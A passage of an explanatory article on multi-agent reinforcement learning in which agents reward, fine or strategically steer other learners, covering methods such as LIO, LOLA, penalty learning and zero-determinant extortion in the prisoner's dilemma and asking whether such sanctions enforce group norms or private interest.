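# Learning Agents That Use Rewards and Penalties to Steer Other Learners: Group Norm or Private Interest

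## Learning agents, sanctions and the question of whose interest they serve

Reinforcement learning trains computer programs by trial and error. The program, called an agent, acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to do more of whatever earned more. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents share an environment, each with its own rewards, and each agent's actions affect what the others earn. Some researchers also let agents sanction each other, meaning that one agent rewards or penalises another in response to its behaviour. Because the recipient learns from everything it earns, including sanctions, a sanction also changes what the recipient does later.

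A parking fine and a protection racket both change behaviour by threatening a loss, but only the fine enforces a rule that the community holds. When learning agents reward or punish each other, they may likewise be enforcing a group norm or serving a private interest. Researchers can study this question unusually closely in learning agents because they can inspect every agent's rewards and the full record of who punished whom.

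### A game in which everyone is learning

The standard formal setting is the Markov game. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) defines it by a set of agents, a set of possible world states, and a set of actions for each agent. A transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and all the agents' actions. Each agent has its own reward function, and a discount factor between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. In most research on agents with partly conflicting interests, each agent observes only part of the state.

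An agent's policy is a rule that gives the probability of each available action, based on what the agent has observed. In most current systems the policy is a neural network, and the agent learns by changing the network's parameters to raise its return, the discounted sum of all the rewards it collects. With a discount factor of 0.96, for example, a reward 17 steps away counts for about half as much as the same reward now.

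Policy-gradient methods raise the return in small steps. The agent plays for a while with its current policy and keeps track of how much return followed each action. It then shifts its parameters so that actions with high returns become more probable and actions with low returns less so. For agent 1 in a game of two, the update is

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ · ∂V₁(θ₁, θ₂)/∂θ₁

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the two agents' policy parameters, V₁ is agent 1's expected return, and δ is the size of the step. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, call an agent that follows this rule a naive learner. It improves its own return and treats the other agent, θ₂ in the formula, as a fixed part of the environment.

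But θ₂ does not stay fixed. Agent 2 updates its policy in the same way, so agent 1 is always adapting to a policy that agent 2 is about to change. For example, an agent may learn to gather apples all day because its partner keeps the nearby river clean, then find the orchard bare once the partner switches to gathering too. Du and colleagues call this non-stationarity and list it among the basic difficulties of the field. One remedy is to train all the agents together as a single system. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, point out that this usually requires too many resources and is impossible when different parties must develop their agents separately.

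Each agent's actions become part of the histories from which the others learn, so every agent has some influence over what the others learn. In opponent shaping, an agent uses this influence deliberately, acting to change how another agent updates its policy for the shaping agent's own benefit, whereas a naive learner makes no use of it. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) extends the technique to agents built on large language models.

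### Why naive learners defect

A social dilemma is a situation in which each agent gains by defecting, whatever the others do, yet all are worse off if all defect. The smallest example is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect, and Foerster and colleagues use these payoffs (the row player's comes first):

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
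|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Defect** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Naive learners end up defecting in this game. Cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 point and raises its partner's by 2. If agent 1 cooperates with probability p and agent 2 with probability q, agent 1's average payoff per round is 2q − 2 − p. The slope of this payoff with respect to p is −1 whatever the value of q, so each naive update lowers p until it reaches zero. Agent 2's updates likewise lower q to zero. Both agents then receive −2 per round, although mutual cooperation would have given each −1.

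Repeating the game should help, since each player can now respond to what the other did before. The repeated game has infinitely many Nash equilibria, which are pairs of policies where neither player gains by changing policy alone. One is permanent mutual defection, which earns each player −2 a round. In another, both players use tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the other's last move, which earns each of them −1 a round. Cooperation is therefore stable once two agents have found it, but finding it is difficult. Foerster and colleagues gave each agent a policy of five probabilities, one for the first move and one for each possible outcome of the previous round, and ran the training 50 times with pairs of naive learners. The average payoff at the end was −1.98 a round.

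This is probably because cooperating scores better only against a partner who already answers cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection. An untrained partner, whose probabilities are random, seldom does so consistently enough. Defection therefore scores better early on, and once both agents have learned to defect, one that cooperates alone loses a point. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents with larger networks that could take a whole 100-round history into account. These agents also collapsed into mutual defection when each had only one other learner to train against.

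The same algebra shows that a sanction can help both agents out of the dilemma or let one exploit the other. If agent 2 pays agent 1 an amount r each time agent 1 cooperates, the slope that agent 1 follows becomes r − 1, which is positive for any payment above 1. Agent 2 gains 2 from the cooperation, so a payment between 1 and 2 leaves both better off. A penalty above 1 for defecting also makes the slope positive. But agent 2 does not have to cooperate in return. It could impose the penalty, keep defecting, and collect 0 a round, less whatever it loses by punishing, while agent 1 cooperates and gets −3, which is worse than the −2 it got when neither agent could punish.

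### What a sanction looks like

The most direct way for one learning agent to steer another is to give it reward. In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020), each agent uses a learned incentive function to decide how much reward to send the others, and that amount becomes part of the reward they learn from. Agents are penalized for giving, and recipients cannot refuse.

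Penalties more often take the form of an action within the game. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021), an agent can "zap" another with a short-range beam. A hit freezes the target for 25 time steps and leaves a mark that fades after 50 steps without another hit. A second hit while the mark lasts removes the target for 25 steps and deducts 10 points from its reward. The first hit does not directly reduce the target's reward, but a frozen agent cannot gather food. An agent that has another in range and does not zap it has, by the paper's definition, approved of it.

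An agent can also punish another through an authority. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) studies language-model agents that compete to market products on social media, to win users for a chatbot service, or to fish a common lake. Any agent may report another for breaking the rules, and the accused agent can then be removed, after which it receives zero reward. In the simplest version, a single report is enough to remove an agent, and nobody checks whether the report is true.

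Retaliation through ordinary play is a looser, fourth form. Defecting once against a tit-for-tat player gains 1 point immediately but loses 2 in the next round, when that player defects in return. The returned defection works as a penalty, but there is no separate channel for it. It is the same move a greedy player would make, so an onlooker who saw only that round could not tell retaliation from greed.

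Vinitsky and colleagues remove this ambiguity by stipulating that every agent in their games knows which events count as sanctions. They compare the zap to a car horn, which drivers understand as a rebuke even though people also sound it to warn of danger. Even when a zap is known to be a sanction, the agent's reason for firing it remains an open question.

### Regularities, conventions and norms

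Judging whether a sanction expresses a group's norm requires distinguishing norms from other shared behaviour. A behavioural regularity is a pattern that many individuals show, for whatever reason, as when people put up umbrellas in the rain. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, define a convention as a pattern that individuals reproduce because of the weight of precedent. On their account, a norm exists where a pattern of sanctioning encourages some behaviour or discourages its opposite, and that pattern is itself a convention among a large group of strangers.

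From outside, it can be hard to tell whether agents are following a group norm or acting for private reasons. Bicchieri notes in *Diagnosing Norms* that a human custom each person follows for private reasons may look identical to one that people follow because others do. If a field is planted entirely with red berries, every agent may happen to like red best, or the early planters may have chosen red and the rest followed. The planting is a norm only in a third case, where agents who plant another colour get zapped and zapping them is the custom there.

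Under this definition, a single agent that reliably zaps every planter of green berries has not created a norm, because its habit is not yet a convention of the group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* likewise treats norms as a group's rules, which typically appear as regularities that social sanctions keep in place.

### The planter of green berries

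Vinitsky and colleagues built a game in which agents plant and eat red, green and blue berries. Berries of each colour grow faster as that colour takes up a larger share of the field, so the group does best by settling on a single colour. The agents' interests differ over which colour, because half get twice as much reward from red berries as from the others, and half get twice as much from green. Each agent takes on the colour of the berry it last planted, so the others can see which colour it chose.

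Suppose that one agent plants green and a second agent zaps it. The group may have settled on red, in which case the zap enforces a rule that any member might have enforced. Or the second agent may belong to the half that does better on red, and would have zapped a green planter whatever the others were doing. That would be a self-serving sanction, meaning that the sanctioner's own gain, rather than a shared standard, explains its pattern. The zap may also have nothing to do with the planting, since Vinitsky and colleagues note that their agents have reason to zap each other just to compete for berries.

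If the sanctioned agent is a naive learner, the motive makes no difference to it. Planting green has become less rewarding, so it plants less green. The motive matters a good deal more when other agents are watching. Bystanders also learn from sanctions what counts as acceptable, as *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) emphasises. The agents that Vinitsky and colleagues designed learn norms this way. They infer from observed sanctions what the group disapproves of, and then punish it. In a group of such agents, a few that prefer red and zap others for their own benefit could lead agents who gain nothing from red to join in the punishment.

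Whether a rule benefits the group does not settle whether it is a norm, because real norms can be pointless. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2020) had agents punish each other for eating a poisonous berry, then added a taboo on a harmless one. With the arbitrary taboo, agents learned to enforce and obey the taboos faster and more stably. Nor does a punisher's profit show that it is serving only its private interest. It may also be enforcing a rule that everyone else enforces, as an agent that prefers red does in a group that has settled on red. The evidence has to come from the pattern of sanctions over many occasions, because a single zap cannot distinguish a group norm from a private interest.

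Researchers have approached such patterns in four ways. Yang and colleagues treat sanctions as a private tool that an agent learns to use to increase its own extrinsic return, the total reward it gets from the environment, excluding sanctions and internal bonuses. Vinitsky and colleagues, whose approach fits the wider theory of Leibo and colleagues, treat sanctions as a group's judgement, and a transgression as any behaviour that resembles what the group has punished before. Meulemans and colleagues, and later Weis and colleagues, see mutual steering as a route to cooperation, because agents that have each learned to exploit adaptable partners push each other towards cooperating when they try to steer one another. Ye and Steinhardt regard enforcement as a design problem, because some agents will use a reporting system against their rivals, and how the system weighs reports then determines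 whether the punishment falls on the rule-breakers.

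## Agents that learn what to pay others

If a sanction is a private tool, an agent rewards others to raise its own return. The obvious way to build such an agent is to make giving rewards one of its actions and use ordinary reinforcement learning to teach it when giving them is worthwhile.

### Giving as one more action

Lupu and Precup (2020), in *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested gifts between agents in Harvest, a game in which ten agents share an orchard. Each apple is worth 1 point to the agent that eats it. Apples regrow only near other apples, so a patch that has been stripped stays bare for the rest of the episode (one complete play of the game). Agents can also fire a beam that removes another agent for 25 steps. Lupu and Precup added an action that lets an agent give a gift of 1 point, split among all the agents in range.

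They compared three ways of funding the gifts. Under zero-sum gifting, the giver loses whatever it gives. In the other two versions, agents have a budget that they can spend only on gifts, either 40 points per episode or 1 point for every two apples collected, so giving doesn't reduce their own reward.

Agents that could not give gifts learned to gather greedily, and their harvest collapsed from about episode 1,500 to episode 3,500. It recovered only when they learned to shoot each other often enough to keep the number of gatherers down. Harvests collapsed in the same way in both budget versions. The zero-sum agents avoided the collapse and settled into their best performance nearly 2,000 episodes before the others.

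Lupu and Precup attribute the zero-sum agents' results mainly to their learning to shoot early. At the start of training, agents explore by taking many random actions, so they often give by accident. Under the zero-sum rule, an accidental gift takes a point from the giver whenever someone is in range. The agents therefore learned to shoot whoever stood in front of them, and they were already good shots when the orchard needed fewer gatherers. Gifts may also have encouraged a little restraint, since the zero-sum agents were slower to turn greedy in tests with both beams switched off. But under all three rules, giving dwindled to almost nothing, because each agent does best by keeping its own points while receiving gifts from others.

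Gifts can work better where the obstacle is risk. In a Stag Hunt, two agents do best by hunting stag together, but one that hunts stag alone gets nothing. *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (2021) points out that a gift during training can encourage the partner to try hunting stag by making it less risky.

Yang and colleagues use a small game they designed, the Escape Room, to explain why ordinary reinforcement learning has trouble learning to give rewards. In the two-player version, one agent must pull a lever, losing 1 point, before the other can leave through a door and collect 10. Suppose the agent heading for the door can give its partner 2 of its own points for pulling the lever. The partner must receive this reward and update its policy, perhaps many times, before it pulls the lever reliably, so the giver benefits only in later episodes. Ordinary reinforcement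 learning credits an action only with rewards that follow in the same episode, so it counts the points the giver loses but not the later benefit.

### A planner that looks one update ahead

Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018), in *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, had already found a way to avoid this delay. They used a planning agent outside the game that observes the players' actions and gives out rewards or fines to maximise the sum of the players' original payoffs. The payments affect this sum only through what the players learn from them, so the planner cannot learn from an ordinary gradient. Baumann and colleagues therefore had the planner calculate each player's next policy update, including the effect of the payments, and choose the payments that would make the sum highest after that update.

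The test of the planner used pairs of naive learners in a prisoner's dilemma that paid each player 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. After 4,000 episodes without the planner, the probability that both players cooperated was 0.004%. With the planner, it was 98.7%, averaged over ten runs. When the planner had to estimate the relevant values from sampled play instead of calculating them exactly, that probability fell to 61.3%, and the planner handed out about four times as much per round.

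Cooperation did not always continue after the incentives stopped. Baumann and colleagues switched the planner off and let the players continue for another 4,000 episodes. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation fell back to 0.48%. In the Stag Hunt, it stayed at 99.6%, because neither player gains by abandoning a joint hunt.

This planner gains nothing from the game itself and tries to increase the players' total return. Yang and colleagues had each player use a similar calculation to increase its own extrinsic return.

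### How LIO sets a payment

The method is called Learning to Incentivize Others, or LIO. Every LIO agent both gives and receives rewards, but for simplicity this description treats agent 1 as the giver and agent 2 as the recipient. Agent 1 has an ordinary policy and a separate incentive function, which is a neural network with parameters η₁. The network takes in agent 1's observation and agent 2's action, and outputs a reward for agent 2 between zero and a fixed maximum.

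The two agents first play an episode with their current policies. At each step agent 2 receives

total reward₂ = environment reward₂ + payment from agent 1

and afterwards it updates its policy by the naive learner's rule, with the payments counted in its return. Its new policy parameters, θ₂′, therefore depend on η₁, since different payments would have produced a different update.

The agents then play a second episode with their updated policies, which shows agent 1 what its payments have achieved. Agent 1 adjusts its incentive function to raise

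J₁ = agent 1's extrinsic return in the second episode − α · payments agent 1 made in the first

where α sets how heavily the cost of giving counts. The payments cannot affect the first term directly. They affect it by changing agent 2's policy, so the gradient of that term is a product of two factors, by the chain rule:

(∂θ₂′/∂η₁) · (∂ extrinsic return₁/∂θ₂′)

The first factor measures how a small change in the payments would have altered agent 2's update. The second measures how much agent 1 gains or loses when agent 2's policy shifts. If there are several recipients, agent 1 sums the product of these two factors over all of them.

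In the prisoner's dilemma these factors are simple. Let agent 1 pay c when agent 2 cooperates and d when it defects, and let q be agent 2's probability of cooperating. Agent 2's update is then

q′ = q + k(c − d − 1)

where k is a positive constant. The familiar threshold of 1 point now applies to the gap between the two payments. Since agent 2's cooperation is worth 2 points a round to agent 1, agent 1's own update raises c and lowers d at equal rates. Yang and colleagues use this to prove that two LIO agents with exact gradients converge to mutual cooperation.

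The gain of 2 is the same whether agent 1 cooperates or defects, so it gives agent 1, the giver, no incentive to cooperate. Two LIO agents end up cooperating because each rewards the other for doing so. When only one of them can give rewards, that agent lacks this incentive.

The method was sensitive to the weight α. If α is too large, the cost term drives payments to zero before either agent has learned what effect payments can have, while nothing discourages pointless giving if α is zero. The giver also earned less and paid more than it needed to in a variant that used a single episode for both updates instead of waiting for the second.

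So far agent 1 has known agent 2's policy parameters and how they change. In the decentralised version, it has to estimate the parameters by finding those that best explain agent 2's observed actions. It then simulates agent 2's next update and adjusts its payments accordingly. It still needs to observe or estimate what agent 2 sees and what rewards agent 2 receives, and it must know that agent 2 learns by reinforcement. Yang and colleagues argue that sensible payment would require most of this information anyway. Agent 1 could plausibly have this information in a small game where everything is visible, but this is much less plausible between agents built by different companies.

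### What the agents learned to pay for

In 20 runs of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, pairs of LIO agents came close to a joint reward of −2 a round, the total for mutual cooperation.

The best joint return in the Escape Room is 9 for two players, because one collects 10 and the other loses 1, and 8 for three players when two must pull the lever. LIO agents came close to both figures in 20 runs each, and the decentralised version also solved both games, though more slowly. Ordinary policy-gradient agents finished with negative joint returns. Adding a give-reward action to them sometimes worked, but the results varied widely from run to run, which supports the argument about delayed effects.

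The third game, Cleanup, is closer to a real division of labour. Two agents earn a point for each apple they collect, but apples grow only if somebody clears waste from a river, and an agent standing at the river cannot pick apples. In five runs on each of two maps, LIO agents collected far more than agents trained by standard methods, and approached the score of a system trained centrally on the joint reward. One agent collected nearly all the apples and paid the other to clean.

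Yang and colleagues tested what the harvester was rewarding by pairing it at intervals with scripted partners. One cleaned successfully, one fired its cleaning beam and missed, and one just moved about in the river. At several points in training, the harvester gave much larger rewards for successful cleaning than for a miss. Later it began rewarding misses too, probably because its real partner no longer missed, so its training data no longer included misses.

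Agents gradually stopped making payments that brought them no benefit. In the Escape Room, the agents at the lever stopped paying the agent that left through the door, while the lever-pullers continued to receive payments. By the end of training in Cleanup, only harvesters paid cleaners. Payments that serve the giver's private interest should follow this pattern, since the agent pays only for conduct that raises its own return.

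LIO's success also depends on the scale of the rewards. Altmann, Phan and colleagues found in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) that LIO cooperated well in the prisoner's dilemma with its original payoffs but deteriorated when they multiplied every payoff by the same factor, although this leaves the dilemma unchanged. A cap on payments can illustrate the difficulty. Yang and colleagues allowed payments of up to 3, and if every payoff tripled, the payment needed to induce cooperation would reach that cap.

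Altmann and colleagues propose an alternative, DRIVE, which ties the incentive to differences between rewards. An agent that does at least as well as it expected announces its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with the gap between its own average reward and the announced one, and both sides adjust their rewards by that gap. When one player defects and gets 0 while the other cooperates and averages −3, the exchange swaps their rewards, so defection loses its advantage however the rewards are scaled. But the defector has to announce its reward and accept the deduction. A purely self-interested agent would have no reason to do either, so DRIVE works more like a rule built into every agent than a tool an agent would choose to use.

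### Who keeps the gain

Yang and colleagues also paired one LIO agent with a plain policy-gradient agent that could receive payments but not make them. In the prisoner's dilemma, their joint reward settled near −3 a round, with the LIO agent defecting and its partner cooperating. This follows from the gradients above, because the LIO agent has a reason to pay its partner to cooperate but receives no payment for cooperating itself.

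Yang and colleagues report only the joint reward, so the division in the following table is calculated from the payoffs. The calculation assumes that the sanctioning agent bears the full cost of any payment. The table also includes a threatened fine for comparison.

| Arrangement | Sanctioning agent | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Both defect, no sanctions | −2 | −2 |
| Sanctioner defects and pays just over 1 for cooperation | about −1 | about −2 |
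| Sanctioner defects and pays just under 2 for cooperation | about −2 | about −1 |
| Sanctioner defects and threatens a fine of just over 1 for defection | about 0 | about −3 |
| Both cooperate, no sanctions | −1 | −1 |

The smallest payment that gets the recipient to cooperate leaves it no better off than under mutual defection. The joint reward rises from −4 to −3, and the giver keeps practically all of the gain. A larger payment would give the recipient some of the gain, but a giver that deducts payments from its own reward has no reason to offer one.

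In the prisoner's dilemma experiment, Yang and colleagues set α to zero, so the giver ignored the cost of its payments. Payments could therefore rise towards the cap of 3, and the recipient may have gained quite a lot from them. *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024) objects that LIO's payments do not come out of the giver's own reward and so change the game the agents are meant to solve. The objection is strongest in this experiment, because the giver loses nothing by giving. The result therefore does not show that agents would give up their own reward to get others to cooperate.

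An unequal version of the Escape Room gives more direct evidence of a recipient losing out. Only one agent can use the door, and the other can only pull the lever, for a negative reward, or stay where it is and receive zero. A LIO agent at the door brought the pair close to the maximum joint return of 9. Its partner, a policy-gradient agent, ended with an average reward below zero even with the incentives included, so it would have done better to stay where it was. Yang and colleagues explain that the giver does not have to offset the partner's loss throughout training. Once early incentives have taught the partner to pull the lever and it has largely stopped exploring, it can keep pulling even when the incentives no longer offset the loss.

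Chelărescu (2021) devoted a master's thesis, *Mitigating Exploitation caused by Incentivization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, to this effect. The thesis counts an agent as exploited if it earns less, payments included, than it would have earned by learning independently. Chelărescu lowered the reward at the door to 1.1, so that independent agents learned to stay still and earn zero. With two LIO agents, one took the reward at the door while the other kept pulling the lever after the payments had stopped.

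Chelărescu then gave the agents an action for rejecting payments. Exploitation fell, but so did cooperation, and both agents ended up staying where they were. The test was severe because pulling the lever carries a penalty of 1 and opening the door earns 1.1, leaving only 0.1 to share. The option to refuse might reduce cooperation less where there is more to share.

An agent that rewards others can end up worse off than they do, particularly when it badly misjudges how much to give. When Chelărescu ran LIO in Cleanup, the agent that cleaned the river finished with about +100 and the harvester that rewarded it with about −60, while independent agents earned about +5 each. Whenever the harvester tried to give less, the cleaner stopped cleaning.

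Yang and colleagues' agents still maximise their own individual rewards, and the researchers describe preventing an agent from "misusing the incentive function to exploit others" as an open problem. They also suggest that a more intelligent recipient might accept some incentives and refuse others, depending on how it judges the giver's behaviour.

### Fines and threats

LIO agents can reward other agents but not penalise them, because the incentives they give are never negative. A penalty can produce the same change in behaviour, and an agent has to impose it only when the recipient defects, whereas it has to give a reward every time the recipient cooperates. Baumann and colleagues' planner, which could use both, rewarded cooperation while it was rare. Once the players cooperated most of the time, it stopped rewarding them and relied on punishing defection, and the amount it had to hand out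 fell towards zero.

Fines are also less visible than payments once they work. In a group that relies on payments, the record contains a transfer for nearly every act of cooperation. When an effective threat of fines keeps order, agents mostly comply and are rarely fined, so an observer has little evidence of whose interest the threat serves.

In *Learning to Penalize Other Learning Agents*, Schmid, Belzner and Linnhoff-Popien let agents learn to fine each other directly. Each agent chooses its own move and also names a move for which it will fine its partner. If the partner makes that move, the fine passes from the partner to the punisher. Punishing usually leaves the punisher worse off, so everyone would prefer to leave it to someone else. Schmid and colleagues let the punisher keep the fine to remove that temptation.

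In a two-player prisoner's dilemma, their agents consistently reached mutual cooperation after about 500 rounds. The researchers also tested groups of 32, 64 and 128 agents deciding whether to contribute to a public good. In each round, each agent could fine a new random partner. More than 90% of the agents cooperated in groups of every size, while cooperation without fines was low and unstable.

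The pattern of fines looks less reassuring than the level of cooperation. In the group of 64, about 50 agents ended up cooperating and fining defectors, around 10 cooperated but fined other cooperators, and about 4 defected and fined cooperators. With hardly any defectors left, fining cooperators is more profitable, since nearly every partner will trigger the fine. The fine in this group was 160 points and a contribution was 1, so it is surprising that more agents did not switch. They may have stopped experimenting, because Schmid and colleagues reduced random exploration almost to zero during training. Schmid and colleagues give this as a possible reason why learning settled down in the two-player game. The majority looks like a community enforcing a rule, but the same profit motive also sustained a minority that fined agents for cooperating.

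In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026) call it unrealistic to assume that punishers profit from punishing. In their method, punishing lowers the punisher's own reward. Each agent first trains a network to predict which of a partner's actions would most reduce the agent's own reward. It treats those actions as defection and penalizes the worse ones more heavily. It also punishes a partner less often if that partner's defections do not decline.

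Tang and colleagues' simplest test is a public goods game with five players. A player that contributes 1 point gets back only 0.6, losing 0.4 overall. If the other four each fine a player that contributes nothing, a fine of just over 0.1 from each makes contributing worthwhile. In simulations, a fine of 0.3 produced full cooperation for every amount they tried deducting from the punisher, up to 1.4 points. The method also did well in the Coin Game, where an agent earns 1 point for any coin it takes, but its partner loses 2 if the coin is the partner's colour. The profit-making punishers modelled on Schmid and colleagues' design kept taking each other's coins in that game.

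But in Tang and colleagues' method, a fixed formula converts the predicted damage and the record of past fines into a punishment, so the agents do not decide for themselves whether punishing is worth what they lose by it. The designers have supplied the willingness to punish that Schmid and colleagues tried to create by making punishment profitable. The agents do learn what to punish, but only from their own losses. This makes no difference in the public goods game, because a player that withholds its contribution harms every other member of the group. Where an action hurts one agent and benefits the rest, the same method would teach that agent to treat the action as defection and fine whoever took it.

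## Steering a learner through ordinary play: opponent shaping and extortion

An agent (the "shaper") can steer another learner using only its moves in the game, without payments or fines. As in tit-for-tat, the shaper sanctions its partner through how it plays next. A partner that learns from its payoffs adapts to these replies much as it would to a schedule of fines. The shaper has to find a way of playing that teaches its partner to do what suits the shaper.

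### Looking one update ahead

Foerster and colleagues introduced opponent shaping to reinforcement learning with a method they call LOLA, after the title of their paper. A naive learner tries to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂), its return against the other agent's present policy. A LOLA agent tries to raise its return against the policy that the other agent will have after its next update:

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), with Δθ₂ = η · ∂V₂(θ₁, θ₂)/∂θ₂

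Here Δθ₂ is the step that agent 2 would take as a naive learner, and η sets the size of that step. The step depends on θ₁, because agent 1's way of playing determines which changes pay off for agent 2. Foerster and colleagues approximate this objective for small steps and follow its slope, which gives the update

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ · ∂V₁/∂θ₁ + δη · (∂V₁/∂θ₂) · (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂)

Without its last term, this rule is the same as the naive learner's. The last term is the product of two quantities. The first is how much agent 1 gains from a shift in agent 2's policy, and the second is how much a change in agent 1's play alters the direction in which agent 2 learns. LIO uses a similar product, with payments in place of agent 1's play.

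In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the last term is zero. Agent 2 loses 1 point by cooperating whatever agent 1 does, so agent 1 has no influence on what agent 2 learns. Repetition changes this. Suppose agent 1 cooperates with probability a if agent 2 cooperated in the previous round, and with probability b if agent 2 defected. Agent 2, to keep things simple, cooperates with the same probability q in every round. Ignoring discounting, agent 2's average payoff then changes with q at a slope of

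2(a − b) − 1

The difference between a and b now gives agent 2 its incentive to cooperate, as payments did in LIO, and agent 2 learns to cooperate once that difference exceeds ½. LOLA's last term pushes a up and b down, towards tit-for-tat, where a is 1 and b is 0. The naive part of the update pushes both down, because agent 1 loses a point each time it cooperates, so the look-ahead step has to be large enough to outweigh the naive part.

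When Foerster and colleagues paired a LOLA agent with a naive learner in the repeated game, the LOLA agent averaged −1.28 a round and the naive learner −1.54. Both did better than two naive learners paired together, who end up with roughly −2 each, and the LOLA agent gained more.

To do this, LOLA needs the other agent's payoffs and policy parameters, or an estimate of the parameters from observed moves. It also assumes that the other agent is a naive learner, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. The method looks only one update ahead, so it cannot accept a loss now in order to steer the other agent, over fifty updates, towards behavior that would be more profitable. Foerster and colleagues suspected that LOLA agents could themselves be exploited. They found no gain from adding a further level of look-ahead against LOLA, but they expected that an adversary that searched more widely might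 succeed.

### Taking most of the gain

Agent 2 starts to cooperate as soon as a − b exceeds ½, so agent 1 doesn't need to play full tit-for-tat. It could set a to 0.6 and b to 0, cooperating after 60% of agent 2's cooperative moves and never after a defection. Agent 2 still does best by always cooperating. It then averages −1.8 a round, and agent 1 averages −0.6. Both do better than the −2 they would get from mutual defection, but agent 1 gets seven-eighths of the combined gain.

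This is extortion, a strategy that makes cooperation the other player's best reply while giving the extortioner the larger share of the gain. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, discovered a whole family of such strategies. Let s_X and s_Y be the long-run average payoffs of the extortioner X and the other player Y, and let P be the payoff for mutual defection. X can then enforce the relation

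s_X − P = χ(s_Y − P)

whatever Y does. The number χ is the extortion factor. With χ = 3, every point that Y gains over mutual defection brings X three.

With the payoffs used here, where P is −2, the following strategy enforces a factor of 3. The third column is the extortioner's chance of cooperating next minus its last move, counted as 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting.

| Last round | Extortioner's chance of cooperating next | Change from its last move | Extortioner's payoff above −2 | Other player's payoff above −2 |
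|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 0.8 | −0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 0.3 | −0.7 | −1 | 2 |
| Only the other player cooperated | 0.5 | +0.5 | 2 | −1 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Press and Dyson proved the relation with determinants, which is why they call the wider class "zero-determinant" strategies. The table allows a shorter argument. Over a long game, the changes in the third column must average zero, because the extortioner's rate of cooperation cannot keep rising or falling forever. If a player's gain is their payoff above −2, the change in every row is one-tenth of the difference between the extortioner's gain and three times the other player's gain. That difference must therefore also average zero, so the extortioner's average gain is three times the other player's.

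Against a player that always cooperates, the extortioner cooperates in five rounds out of seven. It averages about −0.71, a gain of 1.29 over mutual defection, while the cooperator averages about −1.57, a gain of 0.43.

A naive learner moves towards this outcome even if it starts by always defecting. Suppose it cooperates once after a round of mutual defection and then goes back to defecting. It loses 1 point by cooperating. The extortioner then cooperates with probability 0.5 in the next round, and after each round in which it cooperates, it does so again with probability 0.3. Each time the extortioner cooperates, the learner gets 2 points more than under mutual defection. The learner gains about 1.43 points on average this way, which is more than the 1 point it lost, so its next update makes cooperation more likely. In Press and Dyson's simulations, which used different payoffs, every learner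 reached full cooperation, but they did not prove that every path of small improvements ends there.

Raising χ brings only limited gains, though. As χ grows, the extortioner's payoff against a full cooperator approaches −0.5 and the cooperator's falls towards −2, which leaves the cooperator almost no reason to cooperate.

The same mathematics lets a player set its partner's average payoff anywhere between the payoffs for mutual defection and mutual cooperation. With the payoffs used here, a player that cooperates with probabilities 0.8, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.2 after the four outcomes in the table holds its partner to an average of exactly −1.5, however the partner plays. Press and Dyson point out that a player could switch slowly among strategies like this one to reward some arbitrary property of its partner's last 1,000 moves. A learner rewarded this way would learn to follow a rule that nobody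 else in its group holds.

Tit-for-tat also belongs to this family, with χ = 1, so a short record of play may not be enough to distinguish fair reciprocity from extortion. Both strategies usually punish defection and often reward cooperation. A longer record is enough, because a tit-for-tat player never defects after a round in which both players cooperated, whereas the extortioner in the table does so one time in five.

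### Refusing the terms

A player being extorted can refuse to cooperate, which lowers both players' payoffs, in the hope that the extortioner will settle for a smaller share. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division of money and the other can accept it or leave both with nothing. Refusing makes sense only for a player that believes the extortioner might change its strategy. A naive learner never considers that possibility, so it has no reason to refuse. A longer memory would not help it either, since Press and Dyson prove that remembering more rounds than the extortioner gives a player no advantage.

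If the extortioner's strategy really is fixed, refusing to give in achieves nothing, even for a player that understands the situation. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports laboratory games between people and computer players that fit this reasoning. When the games were long enough and people knew they faced a computer, the extortionate strategy earned more than a generous one. More than half of the extortionate players averaged more than the payoff for mutual cooperation. People who know their partner is a machine may well conclude that it will not give way.

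### Turning the other agent's training into a game

Press and Dyson derived their strategies algebraically. In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) built an agent that learned extortion without being given the strategy. Their method, M-FOS, also removes LOLA's restriction to a single update.

M-FOS treats the other agent's whole course of training as one long game, which Lu and colleagues call the meta-game. One step of the meta-game is an entire episode of the ordinary game. At each step:

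- The shaper observes the policies that both agents used in the last episode.
- It chooses the policy that it will use in the next one.
- The agents play that episode, and the shaper's return from it counts as its reward for the step.
- The other agent updates its policy by whatever learning rule it has.

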